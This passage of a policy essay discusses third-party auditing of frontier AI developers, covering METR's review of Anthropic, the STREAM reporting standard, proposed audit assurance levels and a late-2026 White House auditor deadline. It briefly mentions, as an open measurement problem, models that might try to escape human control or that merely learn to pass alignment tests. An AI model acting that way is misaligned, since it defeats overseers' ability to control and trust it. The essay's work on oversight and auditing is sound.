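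Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a deeper objection to relying on private review. She argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. It is hard even to tell whether a company's training has merely taught its models to do well on alignment tests.

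If she is right, readers have less reason to rely on a reviewer's signature in AI than in accounting. An accountant who signs has applied rules that readers can look up. METR's "low" is the judgement of a few capable people in a young field, and other capable people can't correct it unless they see the evidence. This is a strong reason to publish whatever security allows, but a weaker reason to oppose private review in the meantime, because officials have to make decisions now and METR has already told them things that were not in Anthropic's public report.

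### Standards and deadlines for auditors

Researchers have begun to write the rules that Cotra says are missing. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical or biological abilities. Under STREAM, developers should disclose why a test matters for a real threat, how they built and scored it, how they tried to bring out the model's full ability, how well the model and human experts did, and how they interpreted the results.

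A report that followed STREAM on the model that solved 18 out of 100 tasks would have to describe the test conditions, including the lack of tools, and state how uncertain the score was. An official could use STREAM's list to mark what was missing without understanding the biology. But STREAM covers how a developer reports a test, so it would not necessarily reveal a separate run the developer never mentioned. The official would still need a list of every run, or a reviewer who could look for unreported ones.

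*Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to private information, and an evaluation of the developer's practices against relevant standards. It proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

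METR's October review would sit near the bottom of such a scale, since it involved three people reading a single document. The staff METR has placed inside Anthropic should be able to do a more thorough review. A published level would help lay officials most by showing them that the two kinds of review are not equal, even though the same respected organisation carried out both.

In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

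The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards. A developer could sign a contract in December that gives its auditor too little access to check those standards, then say in February that it has kept its promise. The task force could prevent this by requiring companies to reopen the contracts once the standards exist. It could also ask each company to publish the terms, including who can veto a report and what the auditor may say about redactions.
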